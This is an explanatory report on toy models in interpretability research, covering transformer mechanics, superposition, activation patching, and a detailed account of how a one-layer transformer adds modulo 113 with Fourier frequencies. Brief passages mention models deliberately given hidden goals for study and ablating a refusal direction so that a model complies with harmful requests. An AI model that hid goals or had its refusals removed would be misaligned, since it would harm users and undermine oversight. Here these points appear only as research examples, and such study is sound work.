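# Toy models in interpretability: from modular arithmetic and superposition to large language models

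## What toy models are and the terms needed to follow them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers in its mechanistic branch try to work out the computation that turns an input into an output. Developers design the training process, which sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network behaves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody has a list of its true mechanisms to check an explanation against, so a plausible explanation can be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

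A toy model is a small network that researchers train on a controlled task or synthetic data and that is simple enough to analyse almost completely. One of the models in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, uses a matrix of ten weights. For some toy models, researchers know the ground truth, meaning what the network has to represent, because they created the data. For others, they know only the correct outputs and have to discover the mechanism, but they can check a proposed mechanism on every possible input.

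Researchers hope that what they find in toy models also occurs in language models, but nothing guarantees it. Millière and Buckner (2024) warn in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that toy transformers may differ from language models in architecture, training objective and data as well as in size. Elhage and colleagues write of their own results that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, and are far from explaining planning or deception in the largest systems.

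Most of this report concerns two toy models. The first is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their explanation, that it adds by turning numbers into angles, led other researchers to check whether different networks solve the task the same way, and later to look for the same method in language models. The second is the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, which stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions. It led to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers use to separate a language model's internal states into individual properties. Researchers were applying these at billion-parameter scale by mid-2024, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,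 2026).

### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model with 70 billion weights, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is the same wherever the token occurs, and usually adds numbers that encode the token's position. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and the same geometry of lengths and angles applies to vectors of several hundred numbers, which can't be drawn.

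From then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the embedding. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in, and each full layer does this twice, once through an attention part and once through an MLP part. After two layers the stream at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

embedding + attention output 1 + MLP output 1 + attention output 2 + MLP output 2

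*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this picture. The stream does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can examine what each term contributed separately.

The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current position, a head assigns a share to that position and to every earlier one, and the shares add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions' streams, multiplies that average by a matrix, and adds the result to the current stream. The shares determine how much each position contributes, while separate weights determine what information is moved. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic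 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, show why this is needed with the word "bank", whose embedding alone doesn't indicate whether the text is about money or a river. If "water" and "mud" appear earlier in the text, a head that gives those tokens large shares can add information to the stream at "bank" that indicates a river.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron multiplies every number in the incoming vector by a weight, sums the products and passes the total through an activation function. Toy models mostly use ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then scales a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. Without the activation function, the whole row of neurons would be equivalent to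 a single matrix multiplication. Researchers use the term "activations" for the intermediate values of both the neurons and the stream.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The network turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

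Training begins with random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a network that chooses among tokens, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.4 when p is 67 per cent and 4.6 when p is 1 per cent, so confident mistakes raise it the most. Many training runs add weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero. A weight then stays large only if shrinking it would raise the loss enough to counteract the decay. Between two networks with equally good answers, training therefore favours the one with smaller weights.

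### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 8 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13 and the count restarts after 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and we subtract 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 becomes 150 − 113 = 37.

In this task, the input is three tokens, "a b =", and the network has to produce the answer at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to check them all. Each number is a single token with no digits inside it, so at the start of training nothing in the network represents 50 as next to 51, or as a quantity at all. The network learns any such order from the sums. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which introduced tasks of this sort into the subject, compares the job to a Sudoku, because the network gets part of the table of answers and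 has to fill in the blanks.

Researchers train the network on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. A network that has only memorised its training pairs will fail this test. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) compare such networks to the fruit flies used in neuroscience, because researchers can train thousands of the networks and each is small enough to map connection by connection.

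Grokking is Power and colleagues' name for sudden generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. For many training steps, the network answers every training question correctly but scores at about chance on held-back questions. Its score on the held-back questions then climbs steeply.

### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a word being plural, a picture containing a curve, or the text being about a certain bridge. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues consider three possible definitions without committing to any, and Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of a satisfactory formal definition among the field's open problems.

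There is a firmer working assumption about how networks store features, which goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by how strongly it is active. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores redness in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and roundness in the direction (0.8, −0.6). For an input with redness 2 and roundness 1, the activation is

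2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

We can read a feature back by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. For redness, this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and for roundness, 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Both readings are exact because the two directions are at right angles.

Each number in the activation (2, 1) is a mixture of redness and roundness, so a single entry of a vector need not match a feature. In the residual stream there is no reason to expect a match, because one could rotate all the directions, rotate the surrounding matrices to compensate, and get a network with identical outputs. In an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with individual neurons. Sometimes they do, and vision models contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons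 seem to be rare in large language models.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Barez and colleagues adopt a stricter definition, which tests both when a neuron is active and what happens when its value is changed. For example, a neuron for the colour blue should be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its value should push the network's output towards or away from blue things. Under this definition, a polysemantic neuron passes both tests for two or more distinct concepts.

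In the example above, two features used up both dimensions, so a third could not have a direction at right angles to the other two. A network can still represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, an error in reading one feature when others with overlapping directions are active. Interference stays small on average if the features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active.

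### Taking a network apart

Anyone can inspect the weights of a toy model or an open language model, and could write out the entire network as a formula. But Millière and Buckner argue that such a formula would be an absurdly long chain of operations and would not explain why a particular input gives a particular output. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, compare the situation to having a program's compiled machine instructions and wanting source code that a human could read.

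Reverse-engineering a network means recovering that readable version. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. If the test fails, the researcher revises the proposal or splits the network differently. The parts may be heads, neurons or directions. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce one behaviour. Researchers mostly use two kinds of experiment to test their proposals.

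Ablation removes part of a model to see what depends on it. For example, a language model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher replaces the output of one MLP layer with zeros, runs the remaining layers as usual, and measures how far the logit for "Rome" falls. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice because a zero activation doesn't necessarily mean "no information", so many researchers use the part's average value over a dataset instead. With either method, a drop in the logit doesn't show which information mattered. The activations at that point may carry the fact that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and losing any of these could spoil the answer.

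Activation patching narrows the question by replacing activations with those from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it with the same prompt in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that layer's output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the experiment doesn't test how the model handles either feature. Repeating the procedure for each layer shows where the landmark information is. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source would instead show where the model keeps track of the language.

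The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a behaviour needs components A and B together. Copying A from a run where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not has no effect, because B is still wrong, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that A is irrelevant. Copying A from the failing run into the working one breaks the behaviour and shows that A matters. If either component is enough by itself, breaking A has no visible effect, because B still produces the behaviour, while restoring A in the failing run brings the behaviour back. So patching into a failing run tests whether a component is sufficient, patching into a working run tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can give different results for the same component. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that a successful patch does not prove a component is the unique cause, nor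 does a failed one prove it is irrelevant. Each result also holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher tried. Those are a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a language model, whereas for addition modulo 113 a researcher can test all 12,769.

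## Choosing a small model and deciding what would count as transfer

One reason to study a small network is that researchers can test every input. Another is that a researcher who trains the network has all of its weights and can save a copy at any stage of training. The companies behind the most capable language models do not release their weights, so, as Millière and Buckner note, only the teams that train those models can do interpretability research on them.

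Small networks also take little compute to run, and researchers can easily retrain them from new random weights to check whether a mechanism is typical or an accident of one training run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared 36 small language models, from nine training runs at each of four sizes, at 16 stages of training, and did the analysis on a 2022 Mac laptop.

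Researchers can also control what a small network learns from. Millière and Buckner describe how Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Whatever the network represented about the board, it must have learned from the moves. In some toy models, researchers even choose the features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the feature directions are then explicit parameters that anyone can inspect after training. With a language model, researchers must first guess which properties of the text the model represents and then estimate their directions.

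All of these advantages come from leaving something out, and three common designs leave out different things.

### Three designs

One option is to train an ordinary network on an algorithmic task, such as modular addition or Othello. The architecture and training method resemble those of language models, every question has a definite right answer, and the network learns a method for finding it from training. This design leaves out language, with its ambiguity and range of topics, and usually the need to perform other tasks with the same weights.

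A researcher can instead generate the features directly. In the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a list of numbers, mostly zeros, and each number is the strength of one feature. The network has to compress the list into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, then reconstruct it. This setup keeps the shortage of dimensions that language models presumably face, and the researcher can vary how sparse the features are. But it has no tokens, no attention, and no computation beyond storing and retrieving features. It also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, because the middle layer is by construction a sum of feature directions. Researchers can therefore use it to study what follows if language models store features this way, but not to test whether they do.

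The third design, a small language model trained on real text, is the closest to a large language model. It has to handle grammar, names and facts all at once, so its mechanisms compete for the same weights, as they do in a large model. Anthropic's researchers used a one-layer model of this kind when they first decomposed a language model into features. But nobody knows the ground truth, and even a few layers are hard to explain. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 attempt on a four-layer model, in which Bushnaq and colleagues split about 28 million weights into 38,912 simple components and estimated which ones matter for each input. A deliberate search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components that drastically changed the output when ablated.

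### Indirect object identification with two attention heads

Comparing the same behaviour in a toy model and a language model helps show how much a single task simplifies a network. Indirect object identification is one behaviour that allows this comparison. If a text begins "After John and Mary sat down to eat, John passed the salt to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, solves this task. They found a circuit in which several classes of attention heads pass information along in stages.

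*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a simplified version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, three names and a divider, and the network has to produce the name that isn't repeated. After "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". With six names there are 60 possible inputs, and every training step used all of them, so the results don't test whether the network can handle inputs it hasn't seen. The network has attention but no MLP, and its residual stream has eight dimensions.

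With no attention layer, the network gives each of the six names a probability of about 17 per cent. With one attention head, it gives each of the two names in the input about 50 per cent. When Adhikari divided the same number of weights between two heads in the same layer, accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

At the final position, the first head attends to the first two names and adds roughly the sum of the directions for the right and wrong answers. The second head attends, on average, to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. Its output lies closest to the right answer's direction minus the wrong one's. When the stream adds the two outputs, the wrong answer roughly cancels:

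(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The match is approximate because the second head's output also contains some of the sum. It also isn't obvious why the first head is needed, since a pure difference would already give the right name the highest logit. Ablating the first head would directly test whether it is needed.

Much of the simplicity comes from the fixed format. The first head's attention pattern stays the same when Adhikari replaces all the names with one averaged embedding, so the pattern depends on position rather than on which names appear. A network trained without position information reaches only about 70 per cent.

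Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each, and even at this small size, the different arrangement of heads led to a different mechanism. The second head uses the first head's output. A head computes a query at the position that receives information and a key at each position it might read from. The query and keys determine how much attention each position gets, and the value at each position determines what the head copies from it. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100 per cent, removing it from the values cut accuracy by 93 per cent, and removing it from the keys cut accuracy by 27 per cent. The paper's abstract emphasises queries and keys, but these results suggest that queries and values matter more.

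Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated than the task requires because GPT-2 also performs many other tasks. Comparing GPT-2 with the toy network can't establish this alone, because the toy network also has much easier inputs. Real sentences can put the names almost anywhere and add clauses, and Adhikari leaves open how complex the input could become before two heads were no longer enough.

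Researchers at OpenAI found that the size of circuits also depends on how many of a model's weights are zero. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models in which the vast majority of weights are zero and compared one with an ordinary model with the same training loss. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could still perform a set of simple algorithmic tasks, which they had selected by hand, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Since both models predicted their training text equally well, competing tasks cannot be the whole reason circuits in ordinary language models are large.

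### Six levels of transfer

Adhikari's network and GPT-2 both pick the right name, but they use different computations. Whether that counts as transfer depends on what one claims transfers. At least six claims are possible, and each needs its own test.

| Level | What holds in the language model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The same outward pattern appears, such as a sudden jump in accuracy | Take the same measurement in both models |
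| Representation | The activations contain the same information in the same form | Read the information out, and check that the method fails where it should |
| Causal use | The output depends on that representation | Change the representation alone and see whether the output changes to match |
| Computation | The same steps lead from input to output | Intervene on the intermediate steps and rule out other algorithms |
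| Prediction | A number calculated from the toy model turns out to be right | Fix the number before measuring |
| Tool | A method developed on the toy model is useful | Compare it with simpler methods on a task with a checkable result |

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features within one network on a similar scale, and they stress that meeting one level does not necessarily imply meeting the others. A tool may work well on a language model that computes nothing the way the toy model does.

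To test for a representation, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe can also find a feature in a layer before the network has computed it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, gives the example of an image model that has detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes in the layer just before its dog-head detector. A probe on the earlier layer will find dog heads because the parts together predict them well.

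Probes can also miss information that a network represents. Li and colleagues trained probes to report whether each Othello square was black, white or empty, and concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked when the labels instead said whether each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network did store the board as directions, but the earlier probes had looked for the wrong property. The evidence that the network uses this information to predict moves comes from interventions, in which both teams altered the activations to represent a different board and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

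Showing that two networks carry out the same computation is harder, partly because "the same" has no settled meaning. Attention heads have no natural order within a layer, so the third head in one model need not do the same job as the third head in another. Trott proposes comparing components by what they do, when they emerge in training, which layers they are in, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space they occupy.

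Trott tried some of these comparisons on heads that attend to the previous token. In models of all four sizes, such heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve relating their strength to training time accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all the models. The layers in which they appeared varied much more, so even closely related models are similar in some respects and not in others. The measurements show only where the heads attend, not what the models use them for.

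Predicting results in advance protects against fitting explanations to results researchers already know. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind position paper from December 2025, recommends predicting how an intervention will change a model's behaviour. For instance, if a single direction controls whether a language model refuses harmful requests, ablating that direction should make the model comply. A toy model can sometimes provide a numerical prediction, such as how fast the error should fall as a network gets wider, which is a stricter test.

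A tool's success on a toy model doesn't guarantee that it will outperform simpler methods on a large one. Google DeepMind's team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. The team did find the autoencoders useful for discovering things in a model that nobody had thought to look for. It had spent much of 2024 measuring how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but couldn't tell from those measurements whether they would be useful for either purpose.

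### Arguments over whether toy models deserve the effort

Critics including Räuker, Casper and their co-authors object that researchers pick tasks their methods can solve. A task with a neat mathematical structure lends itself to a neat explanation, and success on it provides little evidence about messier problems. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a sympathetic essay on a Stanford website, also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems meant to illustrate a method.

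The history of the modular addition work gives this objection some support. Nanda trained small networks on four tasks that showed sudden learning, and by the first write-up had fully explained only modular addition, although one of the others looked easy. But the choice of task did not dictate the answer. Nanda had not expected the network to add using angles, and found the algorithm by examining the weights. One favourable case is enough to prove that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network, but not to estimate how often they would succeed.

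Another objection is that a network trained on a single task lacks the competing demands of a language model. The modular addition network has many more weights than it needs, and many of its neurons do roughly the same job. In a language model, spare weights could always improve the prediction of some other kind of text, so training favours using them efficiently. This objection is a serious problem for conclusions drawn from algorithmic tasks. It matters less for the superposition model, which has more features than dimensions, so its features have to compete for space. But that model only stores and retrieves features, so different computations don't compete in it.

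People may also remember successes better than failures. If one toy mechanism in ten turned up in language models, it would become a standard example, while the other nine might never be published. Nobody knows the actual proportion, and it would be hard to measure because, as Trott points out, researchers have no clear idea what a representative sample of language models would be. The best protection is to state the claim and its test before looking for the mechanism in language models. Nanda at least posed the question in advance, asking in the first write-up whether language models might use similar Fourier-based algorithms when they learn to add.

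Defenders of toy models can point to biology, where researchers learn about humans from fruit flies and mice. Millière and Buckner draw a parallel between the methods: ablating part of a network resembles studying a brain lesion or removing a gene, despite the major differences between evolved nervous systems and engineered networks. The grounds for expecting transfer are weaker for networks, though. Flies and humans inherited many of their genes from common ancestors, whereas a toy network and a language model share only an architecture and a training method. A mechanism could still arise in both if it is useful for both tasks and easy for training to find. Induction heads, which continue sequences that have occurred earlier in the text, are Trott's main example of a good candidate, because they operate directly on tokens and help with predicting the next one. (In AI safety, "model organism"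 usually means something else: a language model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, such as a hidden goal, in order to study it.)

In retrospect, Nanda was proud of the grokking work but thought people overrated it. Nanda thought it mainly proved that researchers could extract a non-trivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. The techniques were so specific to modular addition and Fourier analysis that Nanda saw little use for them on real models, except perhaps for explaining how language models add. Nanda also warned that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret. Further work on algorithmic tasks seemed "largely played out" to Nanda, unless someone designed a toy model that captured an important property of real ones.

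Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, has since changed its priorities in line with this view. In its position paper, the team gives up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and turns to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. It excludes toy models, and even GPT-2 small, from its list of good places to start, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. The team accepts that such projects can be excellent, but holds them to a higher standard, requiring a convincing link to a safety goal and an objective task for measuring progress. It also wants part of the field to continue with basic science, and names superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across architectures.

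Others still want to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted the same month by one of the researchers behind the sparse-circuit work, argues that the field is finding ever simpler circuits and testing more rigorously whether they match what the network does. In the discussion under the post, one reader proposed going back to toy models, starting with a single layer. In January 2026 came AlgZoo, a collection with networks of fewer than 1,500 weights that nobody had yet interpreted.

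The two sides differ partly over how soon research should prove useful. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five. One reader objected that people can rarely identify a use for the most important discoveries beforehand, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

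## Working out how a small transformer adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads of 32 dimensions each, and an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. It has roughly 226,000 weights. They left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most transformers that would have complicated the algebra.

The training set was 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830 sums, and each of the 40,000 training steps used all of them. The optimiser was AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a weight decay of 1, a hundred times the default. The finished network answers almost all of the held-back sums correctly. Its loss on them is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the wrong answers together typically get a probability of about one in four million.

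Two measurements simplified the analysis. The heads at the equals sign give almost no attention to the equals sign itself (0.1 to 0.4 per cent on average), so each head in effect divides its attention between *a* and *b*. The part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP layer matters little, since ablating it left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to at most 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The logits are therefore close to a fixed matrix multiplied by the 512 neuron activations. The attention heads can't be ignored, because setting their output to zero raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than guessing.

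### Adding numbers by adding angles

Each hour on a clock face takes up 30 degrees, so adding hours means adding angles, and 390 degrees is the same position as 30. The network does something similar with 113 positions instead of 12. Nanda and colleagues called the network's method Fourier multiplication, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called it the Clock algorithm.

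The network uses several such clocks, which differ in how far the hand moves for each step from one number to the next. At frequency *k*, the hand moves *k*/113 of a full turn per step. In radians, the number *n* is at the angle *wn*, where

w = 2πk/113

Adding 113 to *n* adds exactly *k* full turns, so 130 and 17 are at the same position on every clock. The algorithm therefore needs no separate step to subtract 113.

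For each frequency *w* it uses, the network represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. It doesn't have to calculate these values, because training can store them in each number's embedding.

The network then has to add two angles when it has only their coordinates. Adding the coordinates themselves doesn't work, since the result is usually not even on the circle. The standard identities for the sum of two angles are:

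cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Both require multiplying a value that depends on *a* by a value that depends on *b*. This is the hard part for a neural network because its matrices only add scaled copies of their inputs. The products have to come from the attention heads and the activation function.

Once the network has the coordinates of *a* + *b*, scoring the possible answers is easy. For each candidate *c*, it calculates

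cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for each candidate, so they can be stored in the weights, and a single matrix multiplication produces all 113 scores. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only when *c* is the right answer. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these scores over all the frequencies.

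### 50 + 80 with one frequency and with five

The network of Nanda and colleagues relies on five frequencies, which they call its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 700/113 of a turn. That is six full turns and 22/113 of another, or 70.1 degrees. The number 80 is at 1,120/113 of a turn, which leaves 103/113, or 328.1 degrees. The identities give

cos(w(50 + 80)) = 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.79

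sin(w(50 + 80)) = 0.940 × 0.849 + 0.341 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.62

These are the coordinates of a point at 38.2 degrees, or 12/113 of a turn. The number 17 is at 238/113 of a turn, which is two full turns plus 12/113, so its score is exactly 1.

The wrong answer 25 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 17. The two are eight places apart, and eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, nearly a full circle, so 25 ends up 3.2 degrees from 17 and scores 0.998. The number 9, eight places below 17, gets the same score. Choosing a different frequency wouldn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the 113 numbers on the same 113 points of the circle, only in a different order, so some wrong answer is always 3.2 degrees from the right one.

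But the wrong answers that score nearly as high as the right one are different for each frequency. The table gives the scores of answers eight and sixteen places from the right one, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

| Frequency | Right answer (17) | Eight places away (9 or 25) | Sixteen places away (1 or 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
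| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 almost exactly cancels the error from frequency 14 at a distance of eight. It doesn't help at a distance of sixteen, where frequency 52 lowers the score. (The paper's appendix gives frequency 52's contribution there as −0.56, but the formula gives −0.65.) The highest-scoring wrong answers are sixteen places away, and they score only about half as much as the right answer. The trained network weights the frequencies unequally, so its actual margins differ from these.

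Larger margins allow smaller weights. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable as a rival, its logit has to be 6.9 higher. With frequency 14 alone the gap is 0.0015, so the network would have to multiply its scores by about 4,500. With five equally weighted frequencies, it would have to multiply them by only 2.9. Pearce and colleagues say weight decay is why a similar network, trained to add modulo 67, also uses several frequencies.

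### Waves in the embeddings and the logits

Nanda and colleagues support their account with the periodic structure of the network, the matrix that converts neuron activations into logits, the behaviour of individual heads and neurons, and ablations.

They looked for periodic structure with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Each dimension of the embedding is a list of 113 values, one for each input number, and any such list is the sum of a constant and sine and cosine waves at frequencies 1 to 56. If the network had stored the numbers in no particular order, all 56 frequencies would be present to some degree. In the trained embedding, only six are more than negligible, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them.

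The logits have a similar structure. Each candidate answer's logit depends on both *a* and *b*, so its components are products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. Only 20 of the 12,769 components have a significant size. They are the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies, the same products that appear in the identities for adding angles.

The task doesn't require the network to use so few frequencies. An ideal set of scores, with 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer, would contain all 56 frequencies at equal strength. The pattern is therefore evidence about this network's method, although it doesn't show how the network combines the waves.

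### From neurons to logits

Multiplying the MLP layer's output matrix by the unembedding gives a matrix that converts 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. Each column shows how much one neuron raises or lowers the logit of each possible answer *c*. If the proposed algorithm is right, the columns should contain only cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) terms at the key frequencies.

A 113 × 512 matrix can have up to 113 independent directions in the space of neuron activations, but this one can be described almost entirely by ten, a sine and a cosine direction for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from those ten, the difference was less than 0.55 per cent of the original's size.

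They then tested what the activations contain along each direction. The direction that feeds cos(*wc*) should carry cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and the one that feeds sin(*wc*) should carry sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the largest terms they measured were

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

If the two coefficients were equal, this would be an exact multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). The closest such multiple explains 93.2 per cent of the variance along that direction, the lowest of the ten figures. The highest is 98.2 per cent, for the sine at frequency 52.

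The network produces more than 1.4 million logits, 113 for each of the 12,769 pairs. A simpler formula, the sum of five cosines of *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95 per cent of their variance. The formula's loss is 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the network's.

### How the network multiplies

The attention heads can multiply because a head's output is an attention share times the vector it copies, and both can depend on the input. In all four heads, the share that goes to *a* is close to

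½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

where α, β and the frequency differ from head to head. This formula explains between 97.9 and 99.1 per cent of the variance in the shares.

A simplified head with β = 0 shows how a product arises. Suppose it copies sin(*wa*) from the first position and sin(*wb*) from the second. Weighting them by their shares and adding gives

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

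When we multiply out the brackets, the terms that mix *a* and *b* are −α(sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)), which equal −α sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) by the identity above. This is the value the algorithm needs. The remaining terms depend on *a* alone or on *b* alone, and later steps have to cancel them.

Only two of the heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two have almost exactly opposite attention patterns and copy nearly the same information. When one gives more weight to *a*, the other gives less, so their combined output is the sum of what they copy from *a* and *b*. This sum contains all five key frequencies but no products. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these heads compensate by amplifying the waves.

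That leaves the MLP layer to compute the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Most of its neurons specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing waves of a single key frequency and products of two such waves explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. Their effects on the output are specialised too. The 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14, for instance, affect the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine at that frequency. The network therefore runs five calculations largely in parallel, then adds up the results.

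### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Even if this description of the waves is accurate, the network may not need them to add, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the calculation and measured the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 single-frequency neurons by their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
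| Keep only the key-frequency components of the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in the neurons | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

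Even the largest improvement in the table, a 77 per cent fall in loss, changes the probability of the right answer only in the seventh decimal place. The improvements still show that the discarded material contributed nothing useful overall. The large loss in the last row is stronger evidence, because it shows that the network has no backup method.

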